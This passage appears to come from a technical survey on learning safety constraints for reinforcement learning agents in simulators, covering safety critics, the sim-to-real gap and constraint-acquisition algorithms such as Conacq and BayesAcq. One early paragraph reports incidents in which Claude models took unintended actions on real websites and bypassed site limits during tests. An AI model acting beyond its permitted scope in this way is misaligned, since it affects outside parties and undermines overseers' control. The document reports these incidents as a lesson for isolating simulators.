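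The simulator must also contain the relevant hazards, and the agent must encounter them. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes that the practice data cover all the states and actions the agent will meet later. To get closer to this coverage, they used a training algorithm that rewards varied behaviour and had the agent favour actions whose estimated risk was just below the permitted limit, since these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. Neither technique helps with a hazard missing from the simulator, such as skidding on a wet floor when all the simulated floors are dry.

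Finally, the simulator has to be isolated so that nothing the agent does inside it affects the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers separate incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

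### Does the simulator already contain the rules?

If a simulator that recognises failures already contains the safety rules, learning them is pointless. This is true of the card game. To detect an illegal move, the simulator has to test each move against the rules of the game. That test is the constraint, so an engineer can copy it.

With physical hazards, it is usually much easier to detect a failure afterwards than to predict it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a robot falling over or dropping an object is easy to identify, whereas the conditions that lead there are hard to specify in advance. The cart from the previous section shows the difference. Its simulator reports a crash when the distance $d$ to the wall falls to zero or below. A constraint has to judge the cart's next speed, $v$, while the wall is still some way off. The cart will cover $v$ cells in this step, and if it then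 brakes as hard as it can, it will cover $v-1$ cells in the next, and so on down to 1. It therefore stops in time only if

$$d > v + (v-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}.$$

At nine cells from the wall, a cart moving at speed 3 is safe because it needs six cells to stop, but one moving at speed 4 is unsafe because it needs ten. The simulator's code does not contain this rule. The rule follows from the crash test and the way the cart moves, so someone still has to derive it or learn it from cases.

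Srinivasan and colleagues get from detection to prediction by training a neural network, which they call a safety critic. They start from an indicator $I(s)$ that equals 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The critic then estimates the discounted probability that the agent will fail at some point after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

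where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A mask removes every action whose estimate exceeds a chosen limit. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ controls how far back from a failure the warning reaches. When the cart accelerates to speed 4 at nine cells from the wall, it crashes three steps later even if it brakes, so the correct estimate is $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^3$. With a factor of 0.9 this is 0.73. With a factor of 0.5 it is only 0.125, which would pass a limit of 0.2 although the crash is certain.

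The objection is stronger if the simulator can run while the agent is working. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) assumes known, deterministic dynamics. Its method checks safety as the robot moves and switches from the learned policy to a backup policy when necessary. For the cart, this would mean simulating hard braking after each speed the policy proposes, and braking at once if the simulated cart hits the wall. If the simulator is accurate and fast enough, the system can stay safe without learning any constraints. An explicit rule may still be quicker to check and easier for an engineer to inspect.

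Often the simulator is too slow for this, or outcomes are random and each check would take many runs. The simulator may also use information the real agent doesn't have. A driving simulator has a pedestrian's exact position, so it can detect a collision even when the pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The real car's sensors cannot see through the van, so the car needs a rule based on what it can observe, such as a lower speed limit beside parked vans, and the simulator contains no such rule to copy.

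### How the simulator gap causes errors

Checking actions in the simulator and learning rules from it both depend on the simulator behaving like the real environment. Suppose the cart learned its rule on a dry simulated floor, but the real floor is slippery, so the cart has to spend two steps at each speed before it can slow down further. It now needs $v(v+1)$ cells to stop, twice as many as before. At nine cells from the wall, the learned rule still allows speed 3, but the cart needs twelve cells to stop from that speed. This is a false permission, even though the rule fits every simulated case.

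If the floors were swapped, the cart would learn the rule $d > v(v+1)$ in the simulator. On the dry real floor, this rule would impose a false prohibition by keeping the cart from driving at speed 3 from nine cells away, although it could stop within six.

Other differences between the simulator and the real world have similar effects. If the simulator leaves out a glass door, the model will allow the robot to drive through it, and if a simulated table is larger than the real one, the model will forbid some safe movements around it. Inaccurate sensors can cause both errors even when the rule is right. On a dry floor, speed 3 is safe from seven cells away but not from six. If the cart is six cells away but measures seven, it will crash, and if it is seven away but measures six, it will slow down unnecessarily.

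An engineer can add a safety margin, but it has to match the size of the error. On the slippery floor, a margin of three extra cells stops the cart from choosing speed 3 at nine cells but allows it at ten, even though the cart needs twelve. The error grows with speed, so a margin large enough for high speeds will be needlessly strict at low ones.

Making the simulator more accurate is the more direct remedy, but Hu and colleagues point out that it can take months of tuning, which often has to be repeated for each new task or scene. Sponges, marker traces and pouring water remain very hard to simulate accurately.

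### Do constraints transfer better than policies?

Constraints learned in simulation may transfer to the real world better than policies do. A policy has to choose a good action in every state, while a constraint model only has to exclude dangerous actions and can exclude some safe ones without causing an accident. If a robot's sponge drags more than expected, the robot may fail to clean a whiteboard, but the drag has little effect on whether its arm hits an obstacle. However, an agent maximizing reward will often choose actions close to the limit of what the constraint model allows. A cart rewarded for finishing quickly will drive at the highest permitted speed, where a small error in the braking distance matters most.

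The early evidence came from simulation alone, and Srinivasan and colleagues left tests on real robots for later. They trained their safety critic on one task, then used it to restrict the agent as it learned a harder one. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell in about 5% of episodes while learning. Without the critic it fell about three times as often. In one variant they also increased the friction of the robot's feet between the two tasks, to imitate a small gap between simulator and reality. The critic could be too cautious. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but an unrestricted agent performed better.

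Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, tested their method on a real robot. Between the simulator and reality, they added a training stage called Lab, which was more realistic than the simulator and put more emphasis on safety. A backup policy took over whenever a safety critic classified the robot as too close to danger. Their critic also learns from near misses, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues' critic learns only from whether a failure occurred. Hsu, Ren and colleagues' critic marked a wider zone around obstacles as unsafe, and the robot committed significantly fewer violations both in the Lab stage and in real buildings.

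Hsu and colleagues ran the trials with a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces. They also calculated lower bounds of 70–90% on the robot's expected performance and safety in environments it had not seen. Such bounds assume that the new environments resemble the ones used to calculate them, and even a 90% bound allows failure one time in ten.

Two 2026 studies compared safety with task success. In one, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot moved from a simulator to a laboratory with the same layout. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% over 500 real trials, but its safety rate hardly changed, going from 99.1% to 99.2%. Because the layout was the same, the move introduced sensor noise and motor delays but no new kinds of hazard. The robot had no separate constraint model.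 Its policy was cautious because training had limited the cost of the worst outcomes, so the result concerns a safe policy more than a set of rules.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) comes closer to testing constraints, since it ran the same navigation policy on a real robot with and without a formally verified shield. The policy succeeded in 61.1% of the 18 episodes in each condition, a lower rate than in simulation. It collided in 27.8% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. The sample is so small that a robot with a true collision rate of 10% would have about a 15% chance of completing 18 episodes without a collision. The shield's guarantee also depends on properly calibrated safety sensors.

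Hu and colleagues built SLAC for simulators that are too crude for the robot to learn its task in. Each of their simulators took less than 20 minutes to create from ready-made object models. One contained a whiteboard that the robot could touch but no marker traces to wipe off. There the robot learned a repertoire of short movements instead of learning to wipe the board, and a neural network called a decoder turned each choice of movement into motor commands.

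A choice of movement $Z$ has several parts, each meant to control one feature of the scene, such as the position of the robot's base or the direction of its camera. Training the decoder maximises

$$\sum_i \Big[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \Big],$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Part $Z^i$ should have a clear effect on its own feature $S^i$ and little effect on all the others, $S^{\neg i}$. Hu and colleagues recommend a small weight $\lambda$, such as 0.1, because some features cannot change independently. To keep the movements safe, they added a second reward that penalises large commands, abrupt changes of command, collisions and excessive force.

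With the decoder fixed, the real robot learned four tasks by choosing among these movements. It wiped a whiteboard, with and without an obstacle, and did two jobs at a table, including sweeping rubbish into a bag. It practised each task for 50 minutes. The table below gives totals over the four tasks for SLAC and three other methods, with ten final trials per task.

| Method | Where the robot learned the task | Successes in 40 final trials | Safety violations in real training |
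|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | on the robot, using movements learned in simulation | 33 | 5 |
| RLPD | on the robot, with prior data from simulation | 9 | 130 |
| Sim2Real | in simulation only | 8 | no real training |
| SERL | on the robot only | 0 | 45 |

RLPD and Sim2Real used simulators that included the actual task, but the robot still failed most of its trials. SLAC used much cruder simulators to learn movements that seldom led to violations on the real robot. This supports the idea that knowledge about safety can transfer to the real robot even when knowledge about the task does not. But SLAC also changed several other things, including how often the robot made a decision. Hu and colleagues tested removing some of these features but did not report removing the safety reward, so its contribution is unclear.

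SLAC's safety knowledge also differs from a constraint model. Hu and colleagues wrote the safety reward by hand, and it discourages dangerous movements without forbidding them. Four of the five violations occurred in the task with the obstacle. The resulting restrictions are stored in the decoder's network, so no one can read them as rules.

Real trials can also correct what an agent learned in simulation. *SafeAPT* (2022) starts with a collection of simulator-trained policies, each with a safety score. After every trial on the real robot, it updates its estimates of safety and reward and uses them to select the next policy. A refinement loop could likewise add real failures to its log, but those failures can do damage, so the loop should find as many errors as possible in the simulator first.

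### Learning without unsafe exploration

Some methods aim to avoid failures even during training, which would remove the main reason for a simulator. According to *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020), earlier provably safe methods started from a safe but mediocre policy and gradually extended the region in which it could operate. They usually assumed that the system's dynamics were available, which may not be true of real problems.

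*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a behaviour policy that already stays within a safe set of states. This policy gathers all the experience from which the method learns a better policy. It can be far from optimal, as long as it varies its actions enough to explore.

The difficulty is that the agent never sees what happens when it does something unsafe. Standard Q-learning, which estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action, may overestimate an action it has never tried and then prefer it. Lim and colleagues therefore weight each action by its probability under the behaviour policy. The learning target after a step that doesn't end the episode is

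$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a} \tilde{\pi}_b(a \mid s')\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added for every action, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the result follows it.

Suppose the cart's behaviour policy brakes with probability 0.99 and accelerates with probability 0.01, and the current estimates are 1 for braking and a mistaken 3 for accelerating. Standard Q-learning would give the next state a value of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives 1.06, so the mistake has little influence. The final policy weights actions in the same way, so it would still accelerate about 7% of the time. A constraint that forbade accelerating would reduce this to zero.

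Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes to avoid, and on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In FrozenLake, the learned policy outperformed the behaviour policy that supplied its data. In CartPole, the method usually did well but became too conservative when actions were continuous and it had to estimate the behaviour policy from a dataset. Both are simple environments with well-established solutions.

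The method requires knowing in advance how to behave safely. Lim and colleagues obtain the behaviour policy either from handwritten rules and existing controllers or from a dataset that contains no visits to unsafe states. Users must therefore already have a safe controller or be able to remove every unsafe transition from the data. The refinement loop is supposed to provide much of this knowledge. The method has no step for correcting the safe set if it includes a dangerous state. It also cannot distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones that the behaviour policy never takes, so those harmless actions remain prohibited.

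The two approaches could work in sequence. The loop would learn a constraint model from failures in the simulator, and that model would restrict the behaviour policy during further training on the real machine. If the model still permitted some unsafe states because the simulator differs from the real machine, the second method would assume those states were safe.

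## Learning constraints from recorded safe and unsafe cases

After each batch of episodes, the learner has to find rules that explain the log. In passive acquisition, it uses only the cases already recorded. The next section covers learners that choose new cases to test in the simulator.

Conacq.1, a passive algorithm by Bessière and colleagues, tracks every constraint model that still fits the data. In the earlier example, the small robot has an obstacle $d$ cells away and enough battery for $b$ cells, and it chooses a move of $m$ cells. The learner may use $\le$, $\ne$ or $\ge$ for each pair of variables, so there are nine candidate constraints. It can also express a strict inequality, since $d \ge m$ and $d \ne m$ together mean $d > m$. The engineer's rule, $d \ge m$, is already known, so the learner keeps it and has to decide about the other eight. The correct model is $d > m$ and $m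 \le b$.

### What each case rules out

The correct model accepts every safe case, so it can't contain a candidate constraint that a safe case violates. An unsafe case is less informative because it shows only that the correct model contains at least one of the candidates the case violates, not which ones.

| Case $(d,m,b)$ | Label | Candidates it violates | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,2,3)$ | safe | $d \le m$, $d \le b$, $m \ge b$ | all three are out |
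| $(2,1,3)$ | safe | $d \le m$, $d \ge b$, $m \ge b$ | $d \ge b$ is out too |
| $(2,2,3)$ | collision | $d \ne m$, $d \ge b$, $m \ge b$ | only $d \ne m$ is left, so it must hold |
| $(4,3,2)$ | flat battery | $d \le m$, $d \le b$, $m \le b$ | only $m \le b$ is left, so it must hold |

Conacq.1 stores this reasoning as a logical formula. Let $\kappa(e)$ be the set of candidates that case $e$ violates, and let $a(c)$ stand for "candidate $c$ is in the model". The formula is

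$$T = \bigwedge_{e\ \text{safe}}\ \bigwedge_{c \in \kappa(e)} \neg a(c)\ \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{e\ \text{unsafe}}\ \bigvee_{c \in \kappa(e)} a(c),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Every way of making $T$ true corresponds to a constraint model that fits the log. Note that $\neg a(c)$ only means that the model leaves $c$ out. Once $m \ge b$ is out, the robot is free to move fewer cells than its battery allows, but it doesn't have to.

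The safe case $(2,1,3)$ rules out the candidate $d \ge b$. Without it, the log would also support the explanation that the robot crashed because it had more charge than distance. The safe case has the same distance and charge as the collision and differs only in the move, so the move must have caused the collision. The loop produces pairs like this one when it replays a failure from a saved state with a different action to find the last avoidable mistake, so those retries belong in the log.

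### The strictest and the most permissive model

No case in the log violates $d \ne b$ or $m \ne b$, so both remain unresolved. The learner can keep both, either one or neither, which leaves four models in the version space. The most specific model keeps both and amounts to

$$d > m, \quad m < b \quad \text{and} \quad d \ne b.$$

The most general model drops both and is correct. It allows 20 of the 64 possible cases, whereas the most specific model allows only 8. The most specific model never allows the robot to move three cells, and it allows no move when the robot has two cells of space and two cells of charge.

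Two more safe cases would rule out both candidates. The case $(3,2,2)$ violates $m \ne b$, and $(3,1,3)$ violates $d \ne b$. No single safe case could rule out both, because it would need $d = m = b$, which is a collision.

The most specific model makes 12 false prohibitions, but it makes no false permissions if the candidate set can express the correct rules and every label is right. Under those conditions, it contains all the correct rules, because no safe case violates them. A most general model can make false permissions even then. If the engineer hadn't supplied $d \ge m$, for example, the most general model would be $d \ne m$ and $m \le b$, which would allow a robot one cell from an obstacle to move three cells. No case in the log rules this out, because the engineer's rule kept the robot from ever trying such a move.

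The learner builds the most specific model from the safe cases alone, starting with all the candidate constraints and removing those that any safe case violates. The unsafe cases show which of the remaining constraints are necessary, so they shape the most general model. Spieker proposes revising the rules after failures, but with this kind of learner only safe cases can remove a false prohibition.

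The robot can provide those safe cases only if its rules allow them, and the most specific model forbids both $(3,2,2)$ and $(3,1,3)$. The robot could therefore train in simulation under a most general model and use the most specific one when deployed outside the simulator.

The most specific model is always unique and quick to compute, but there can be a huge number of most general models. For example, ten failures with two separate explanations each give 1,024 models. A designer who wants the agent to act permissively then has to pick one of them.

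### Collapse and convergence

The version space collapses when no model fits all the cases. This happens when, for at least one unsafe case, the safe cases have ruled out every candidate constraint it violates. The cause can be a wrong label or a candidate set that lacks the true rule (see the section on testing). Random outcomes can also cause it. If an action on a slippery floor succeeds once and fails the next time from the same state, the log contains one case with both labels, which no model can fit.

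To check for collapse, the program removes every candidate constraint that a safe case violates, then checks that each unsafe case violates at least one of the remaining candidates. The running time is proportional to the number of cases times the number of candidates.

Telling whether the learner has seen enough cases is much harder. The version space has converged when all the models in it accept the same cases. Different lists of constraints can describe the same model. For example, adding $d \ge b$ to $d \ge m$ and $m \ge b$ changes nothing, because those two already imply it. One case on which two models disagree proves that the version space has not converged, but to prove that it has, a program must show that no such case exists. Bessière and colleagues showed that this problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

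For the robot, a program can compare the four models on all 64 cases. A 9×9 Sudoku grid can be filled in about $2 \times 10^{77}$ ways, so a program for Sudoku needs shortcuts. Conacq.1 can use a list of implications like the one above. It then tests whether the cases and implications together force each remaining candidate into the model. A complete list would usually be too long, so Bessière and colleagues included only implications with two premises.

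### How many cases Conacq.1 needs

Bessière and colleagues tested Conacq.1 on ten problems, with 100 random runs for each. The table shows six of them, from runs that used the implications and were given one safe case at the start. In the Schur problems, the learner must learn that no box may contain two numbered balls and the ball numbered with their sum. In a Golomb ruler, no two pairs of marks may be the same distance apart.

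| Problem | Constraints in the correct model | Share of valid solutions the most specific model accepts after at most 101 cases | Cases until proven convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schur, 6 balls | 6 | 100% | 70 |
| Schur, 8 balls | 12 | 55% | 123 |
| Schur, 10 balls | 20 | 2% | 323 |
| Golomb ruler, 4 marks | 18 | 100% | over 1,000 |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 56 | 8% | over 1,000 |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 810 | 0% | over 1,000 |

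Five of the ten problems converged within 1,000 cases, but none did without the implications. A model can be correct even if convergence hasn't been proven. On the four-mark ruler, the most specific model was already equivalent to the correct one, but Conacq.1 couldn't prove it.

The learner failed on Sudoku for a different reason. Only 288 of the roughly 4.3 billion ways to fill a 4×4 grid are valid, so random grids are almost always invalid. For the 9×9 puzzle, the one valid grid supplied at the start cut the candidate constraints from 6,480 to 3,240. The next 100 grids were invalid and removed no more, because only safe cases, here valid grids, can rule out candidates. The learner was left with four times as many constraints as the puzzle has.

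An agent's log is unlikely to have this few safe cases, because most steps of a partly trained agent are safe. But the safe cases may be too similar. For example, even a thousand safe moves on a full battery would not remove $m \ne b$. Removing it takes a safe move with $m = b$, which on a full battery means moving four cells, and the obstacle is never more than four cells away.

### Learning from wrong labels

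One wrong label can make Conacq.1 permanently discard a correct constraint. For example, a simulator that misses a flat battery can record $(4,3,2)$ as safe, which makes the learner discard $m \le b$. If the log also contains a correctly labelled flat-battery case, such as $(4,2,1)$, the version space collapses, so the engineer finds out that something is wrong. Otherwise the learner returns a model without any battery rule and gives no warning.

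The opposite mistake, labelling a safe case unsafe, produces a false prohibition. For example, a software fault might stop the robot during the harmless move $(3,2,2)$, causing the simulator to report a failure. This case violates $d \le m$, $d \le b$ and $m \ne b$. The earlier safe cases have ruled out the first two, so the learner infers that $m \ne b$ must hold.

Prestwich, Freuder and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier-based constraint acquisition*, propose a more tolerant method called BayesAcq. It derives from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model often used to filter spam, and gives each candidate $j$ a score

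$$K_j = \frac{n^-_j + \alpha}{n^+_j + \alpha}.$$

Here $n^-_j$ is the number of unsafe cases that violate the candidate, and $n^+_j$ is the number of safe cases that violate it. The small constant $\alpha$, normally 0.01, avoids division by zero. With the standard settings, the method accepts a candidate if its score is above 100.

In the robot's log, one failure and no safe case violate $m \le b$, so its score is $1.01/0.01 = 101$ and BayesAcq accepts it. BayesAcq accepts $d \ne m$ for the same reason. No case violates $d \ne b$ or $m \ne b$, so each scores 1 and BayesAcq leaves them out. The two accepted constraints and the known rule $d \ge m$ together form the correct model.

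Now suppose the log has 200 cases in which the robot moved further than its battery allowed, and one of them is labelled "safe" by mistake. The rule $m \le b$ scores $199.01/1.01$, or about 197, and the learner keeps it. Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning constraints through partial queries* that Conacq.1 would discard every model that contains the constraint, while BayesAcq treats the one conflicting safe case as an error once more than 100 unsafe cases violate the constraint.

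Prestwich and colleagues measured this tolerance by changing labels at random. They express scores in decibans, a logarithmic scale on which a score of 100 becomes 20. On a 9×9 Sudoku with correct labels, any threshold above 1 deciban worked. With 1% of the labels wrong, the threshold had to be between 2 and 6, so the standard setting of 20 would have failed. With 10% wrong, only a threshold of 2 worked, and with 20% wrong, none did. They found these ranges by comparing the results with the known rules of Sudoku. An engineer who doesn't know the correct rules would have to look for a gap between high and low scores, and on another problem that gap had almost closed when 10% of the labels were wrong.

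A related method, SeqAcq, uses less data for each decision. *Robust Constraint Acquisition by Sequential Analysis* (Prestwich, 2020) adapted it from a statistical test for factory inspections, in which an inspector stops sampling a batch as soon as the evidence is clear. For each candidate constraint, SeqAcq draws cases in random order and counts those that violate the constraint. It rejects the constraint once $R$ of the violating cases are safe, and accepts it if the number of violating cases reaches $A$ first. The standard values are $R = 1$ and $A = 50$.

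SeqAcq is based on the idea that in a log with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, a false candidate constraint should conflict with both kinds about equally often. The chance that 50 conflicting cases in a row are all unsafe would then be about $10^{-15}$.

If some labels are wrong, $R$ has to be higher. Prestwich tested this on a 20×20 Latin square, a grid in which no value may appear twice in a row or column. The correct model has 7,600 constraints.

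| Wrong labels | $A$ | Constraints learned with $R$ too low | With suitable $R$ | With $R$ too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5,718 ($R = 1$) | 7,600 ($R$ from 4 to 10) | 7,756 ($R = 20$) |
| 10% | 100 | 7,295 ($R = 15$) | 7,600 ($R$ from 25 to 35) | 7,723 ($R = 50$) |

A low $R$ drops correct rules, causing false permissions, while a high $R$ adds incorrect rules, causing false prohibitions. When safety matters more than performance, it is better to set $R$ too high than too low. With 1% of labels wrong, the lowest setting of $R$ lost about a quarter of the correct rules, while $R = 20$ added about 2% too many rules.

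These tests used independent random cases, but the cases in an agent's log are not independent. Suppose the robot has two cells of charge and drives into an obstacle two cells away, and repeats this 50 times before its policy improves. Each collision, $(2,2,2)$, violates $d \ne m$, $d \ne b$ and $m \ne b$. If no safe case has violated the last two, SeqAcq accepts all three, although the 50 records contain no more information than one. Counting identical cases once would help, but the agent's policy would still influence which cases appear. *A statistical approach to learning constraints* describes a later method based on the same kind of test, and says the method's correctness depends on an assumption that does not always hold but is reasonable in practice. Whether it is reasonable in a refinement loop would need checking.

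BayesAcq and SeqAcq also leave out any candidate that no failure has violated. Prestwich gives a practical reason. Random cases almost never break the rule that the variables must not all have the same value, for example, so a learner that looked only at safe cases would include it in nearly every model, and users would soon stop trusting the system. For an agent, though, the same approach would leave out a rule against a rare disaster until the disaster happened in the simulator, whereas the most specific model of Conacq.1 would keep that rule.

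BayesAcq does not guarantee that its model rejects every recorded failure. Prestwich and colleagues suggest listing the failures that no learned constraint explains, as a sign that the candidate set needs more relations. In a refinement loop, an engineer could use this list to look for the missing relations.

BayesAcq and SeqAcq are both fast enough to run after every batch of episodes. Given 10,000 cases and 9,720 candidate constraints, BayesAcq learned the 810 constraints of the 9×9 Sudoku in 0.4 seconds and SeqAcq in 0.05 seconds. They succeeded where Conacq.1 failed partly because their data included 5,000 valid grids, made by rearranging a known one, whereas Conacq.1 had only one valid grid.

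### Rules that carry over to other sizes

The methods described so far learn constraints on a fixed list of variables. Suppose three robots share a warehouse for ten time steps, and the learner finds that no two of them may occupy the same cell at the same time. It stores this as 30 separate constraints, one for each pair of robots at each step, and none of them would apply to a fourth robot.

ModelSeeker, an earlier system by Beldiceanu and Simonis, was a step towards more general rules. It uses only safe cases, arranges their variables in a grid and looks for patterns that hold in every case, such as "all values in this row are different". The patterns come from a catalogue of global constraints, each of which applies to a whole group of variables. ModelSeeker ranks the patterns it finds, and the user chooses among them. It often needs only a few cases, but it misses any rule outside its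 catalogue, and the user must know enough to recognise the correct rules. In their 2023 paper, Bessiere and colleagues mention a project at the French electricity company EDF that combined ModelSeeker with Conacq.1 to model the output of power plants.

*Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and colleagues, 2024) presents GenCon, a system that starts from constraints another method has already learned. It trains a classifier to predict whether a given constraint belongs to the constraint model. The learned constraints are the positive examples, and all other constraints that the same relations could form are the negative ones. GenCon describes each constraint by its relation, by whether its variables share a row or column, and by how far apart they are. If a number in a constraint equals one of the problem's parameters, GenCon replaces it with the parameter's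 name.

The warehouse robots' positions can be arranged in a grid with one row per robot and one column per time step. A decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no questions, could then learn that the model has a $\ne$ constraint between any two variables in the same column. For 20 robots, this one rule generates all 1,900 constraints.

Tsouros and colleagues tested GenCon on Sudoku, Golomb rulers, exam timetables and nurse rosters. For each problem, they trained it on one instance and tested it on nine others. With most classifiers, both precision (the share of generated constraints that are correct) and recall (the share of correct constraints that GenCon generates) were high. Exam timetables were the hardest because several parameters sometimes had the same value. This would happen in the warehouse if there were three robots and they had to stay three cells apart. From that instance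 alone, GenCon couldn't distinguish the required distance from the number of robots, so it might require a distance of 20 cells in a warehouse with 20 robots.

Passive learners often return imperfect models, so Tsouros and colleagues also added wrong constraints to the input or removed correct ones. Most classifiers still performed well when the errors amounted to 20% of the original constraints. An older method, COUNT-CP, found no constraints at all once 5% were missing, because it looks for patterns without exceptions. These errors were random, however. If a refinement loop wrongly learns $m \ne b$ for every robot, the mistake is a regular pattern, and GenCon would extend it to new robots along with the correct rules.

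In *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*, Helmut Simonis describes a system that learns general rules directly from labelled cases. The system receives safe and unsafe cases from instances of several sizes, together with the input data for each instance. It first looks for patterns in each instance separately, using 50 global constraints and constraints between pairs of variables. It then keeps the patterns that occur in every instance and searches for formulas that explain the numbers in them. Finally, it removes redundant constraints and writes the model as both a program and an English description.

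The search for formulas could be useful for physical rules. Suppose a designer runs the cart from the previous section at fixed speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the learner finds that its distance to the wall must exceed 1, 3, 6 and 10 cells. One of the 20 basic functions in Simonis's system is $x(x-1)/2$. Adding the speed $v$ to it gives

$$\frac{v(v-1)}{2} + v = \frac{v(v+1)}{2},$$

which is the cart's braking distance. The formula also gives a limit of 15 cells for speed 5, which the cart has never tried. That limit is right only if the brakes work the same way at higher speeds.

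Simonis tested the system on 15 benchmark problems. It classified all the given cases and all the test cases correctly, and learning and testing took ten minutes in total on one core of a laptop. Even so, one model was wrong. It was for a variant of the chess puzzle in which queens must not attack each other, with pieces that can also make repeated knight's moves. The system had no pattern for those moves. By chance, none of the test cases depended on them, so the model scored 100%, but most of the new solutions it generated broke the missing rule. If such a model were used to constrain an agent, it would permit many unsafe actions despite its perfect test score. The system also assumes that all labels are correct.

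### A neural network as the oracle

Some constraint learners work by asking a person or simulator questions, which is a problem if only an old log is available. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on the labelled cases and uses it to answer the questions instead. The paper concerns puzzles and scheduling rather than reinforcement learning.

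The learner, FastCA, tests the candidates one at a time. For $m \le b$, it would pick values that violate the constraint, such as $m = 3$ and $b = 2$, leave $d$ unassigned, and query the network. If the network accepts the combination, FastCA drops the candidate. If the network rejects it, FastCA looks for the constraint on those variables that explains the rejection. This can take thousands of queries (about 18,000 for a 9×9 Sudoku), but the network classifies each one quickly, and an error affects only the constraints on the variables in that query. With other learners, an early error can make all later results wrong. On Sudoku, the same network gave perfect results with FastCA but a precision of only 29% with QuAcq, an established learner that uses fewer queries.

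The results depended heavily on the training data. Belmecheri and colleagues compared three versions of the network on ten problems. The table shows the precision of the constraints FastCA learned with each version.

| Training data for the network | Sudoku | Job-shop scheduling | Zebra logic puzzle | Exam timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete cases only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| a mixture of complete and partial cases | 94% | 100% | 90% | 86% |
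| partial cases built from the correct constraints | 100% | 99% | 85% | 98% |

The network trained on complete cases classified new complete cases very accurately (99% on Sudoku). But FastCA relies on classifications of partial cases, which the network had not been trained on, and its precision was zero on all ten problems. The learner's overall accuracy on Sudoku was still 96%, but rejecting every candidate would have given the same accuracy, because only 810 of the 19,440 candidates were correct.

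An agent's log consists of complete cases. Some partial cases can be derived from it, because no part of a safe complete case can violate a correct rule. But the collision $(2,2,3)$ doesn't show whether $d = 2$ and $m = 2$ are enough to cause a crash or whether the battery also matters. The most successful version avoided this difficulty by building its training cases from the correct constraints, but a refinement loop doesn't have those constraints. While the simulator is still available, it would be more reliable to answer such questions by running it.

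## Letting the learner choose what to test in the simulator

Conacq.1 could not determine from the small robot's log alone whether $d \ne b$ and $m \ne b$ were real rules. An active learner can construct a case that would resolve this and submit it to the simulator, which acts as the oracle by running and labeling it.

### What makes a test useful

A useful test satisfies all the constraints learned so far and violates at least one unresolved candidate. In the case $(3,2,2)$, the robot is three cells from the obstacle and moves two cells on a charge of two. This satisfies the learned constraints $d > m$ and $m \le b$ but violates the candidate $m \ne b$. If the robot arrives safely, the learner drops $m \ne b$. If it fails, $m \ne b$ must hold, because the test violates no other candidate. The case $(3,1,3)$ settles $d \ne b$ in the same way, so two tests are enough to find the correct model.

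The learner would learn nothing from testing most other cases, because all four models that fit the log predict the same outcome. For example, they all predict a collision for $(2,2,2)$ and a safe move for $(4,1,3)$. They disagree on only 12 of the 64 possible cases, so a case picked at random has less than a one in five chance of being useful.

Tests requested by the learner can include moves that the agent's rules forbid, so they also address the loop's blind spot about false prohibitions.

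### Conacq.2 and its two strategies

Conacq.2, the active version of Conacq.1, uses only membership queries, which are questions about complete cases. To design it, Bessière and colleagues had to decide how many unresolved candidates each test should violate.

Suppose the robot's candidate set also includes $m \le 2$, a ban on long moves. The flat battery at $(4,3,2)$ then has two possible explanations, $m \le b$ and $m \le 2$. The learner could test $(4,3,4)$, a three-cell move on a full battery, which violates $m \le 2$ and, because $d = b$, also $d \ne b$. The move is safe, so one test removes both candidates and leaves $m \le b$ as the only explanation. If the move had failed, the learner would have learned only that at least one of the two rules holds. A more cautious learner would first test $(3,1,3)$, which violates only $d \ne b$, and then $(4,3,4)$. This takes two tests, but each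 one settles a single rule.

Bessière and colleagues call the bolder strategy optimistic. When a test violates $t$ candidates, none of which appear in the unresolved explanations of earlier failures, a safe result leaves $1/2^t$ of the possible sets of constraints, while a failure removes only $1/2^t$ of them. With $t = 3$, a safe result removes seven eighths of the sets and a failure removes one eighth. The cautious strategy uses $t = 1$, so either result removes half.

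The table shows how many cases each strategy needed to prove that it had found the correct model. The last column repeats the results of Conacq.1, which received random cases, one initial safe case and a list of implications between constraints.

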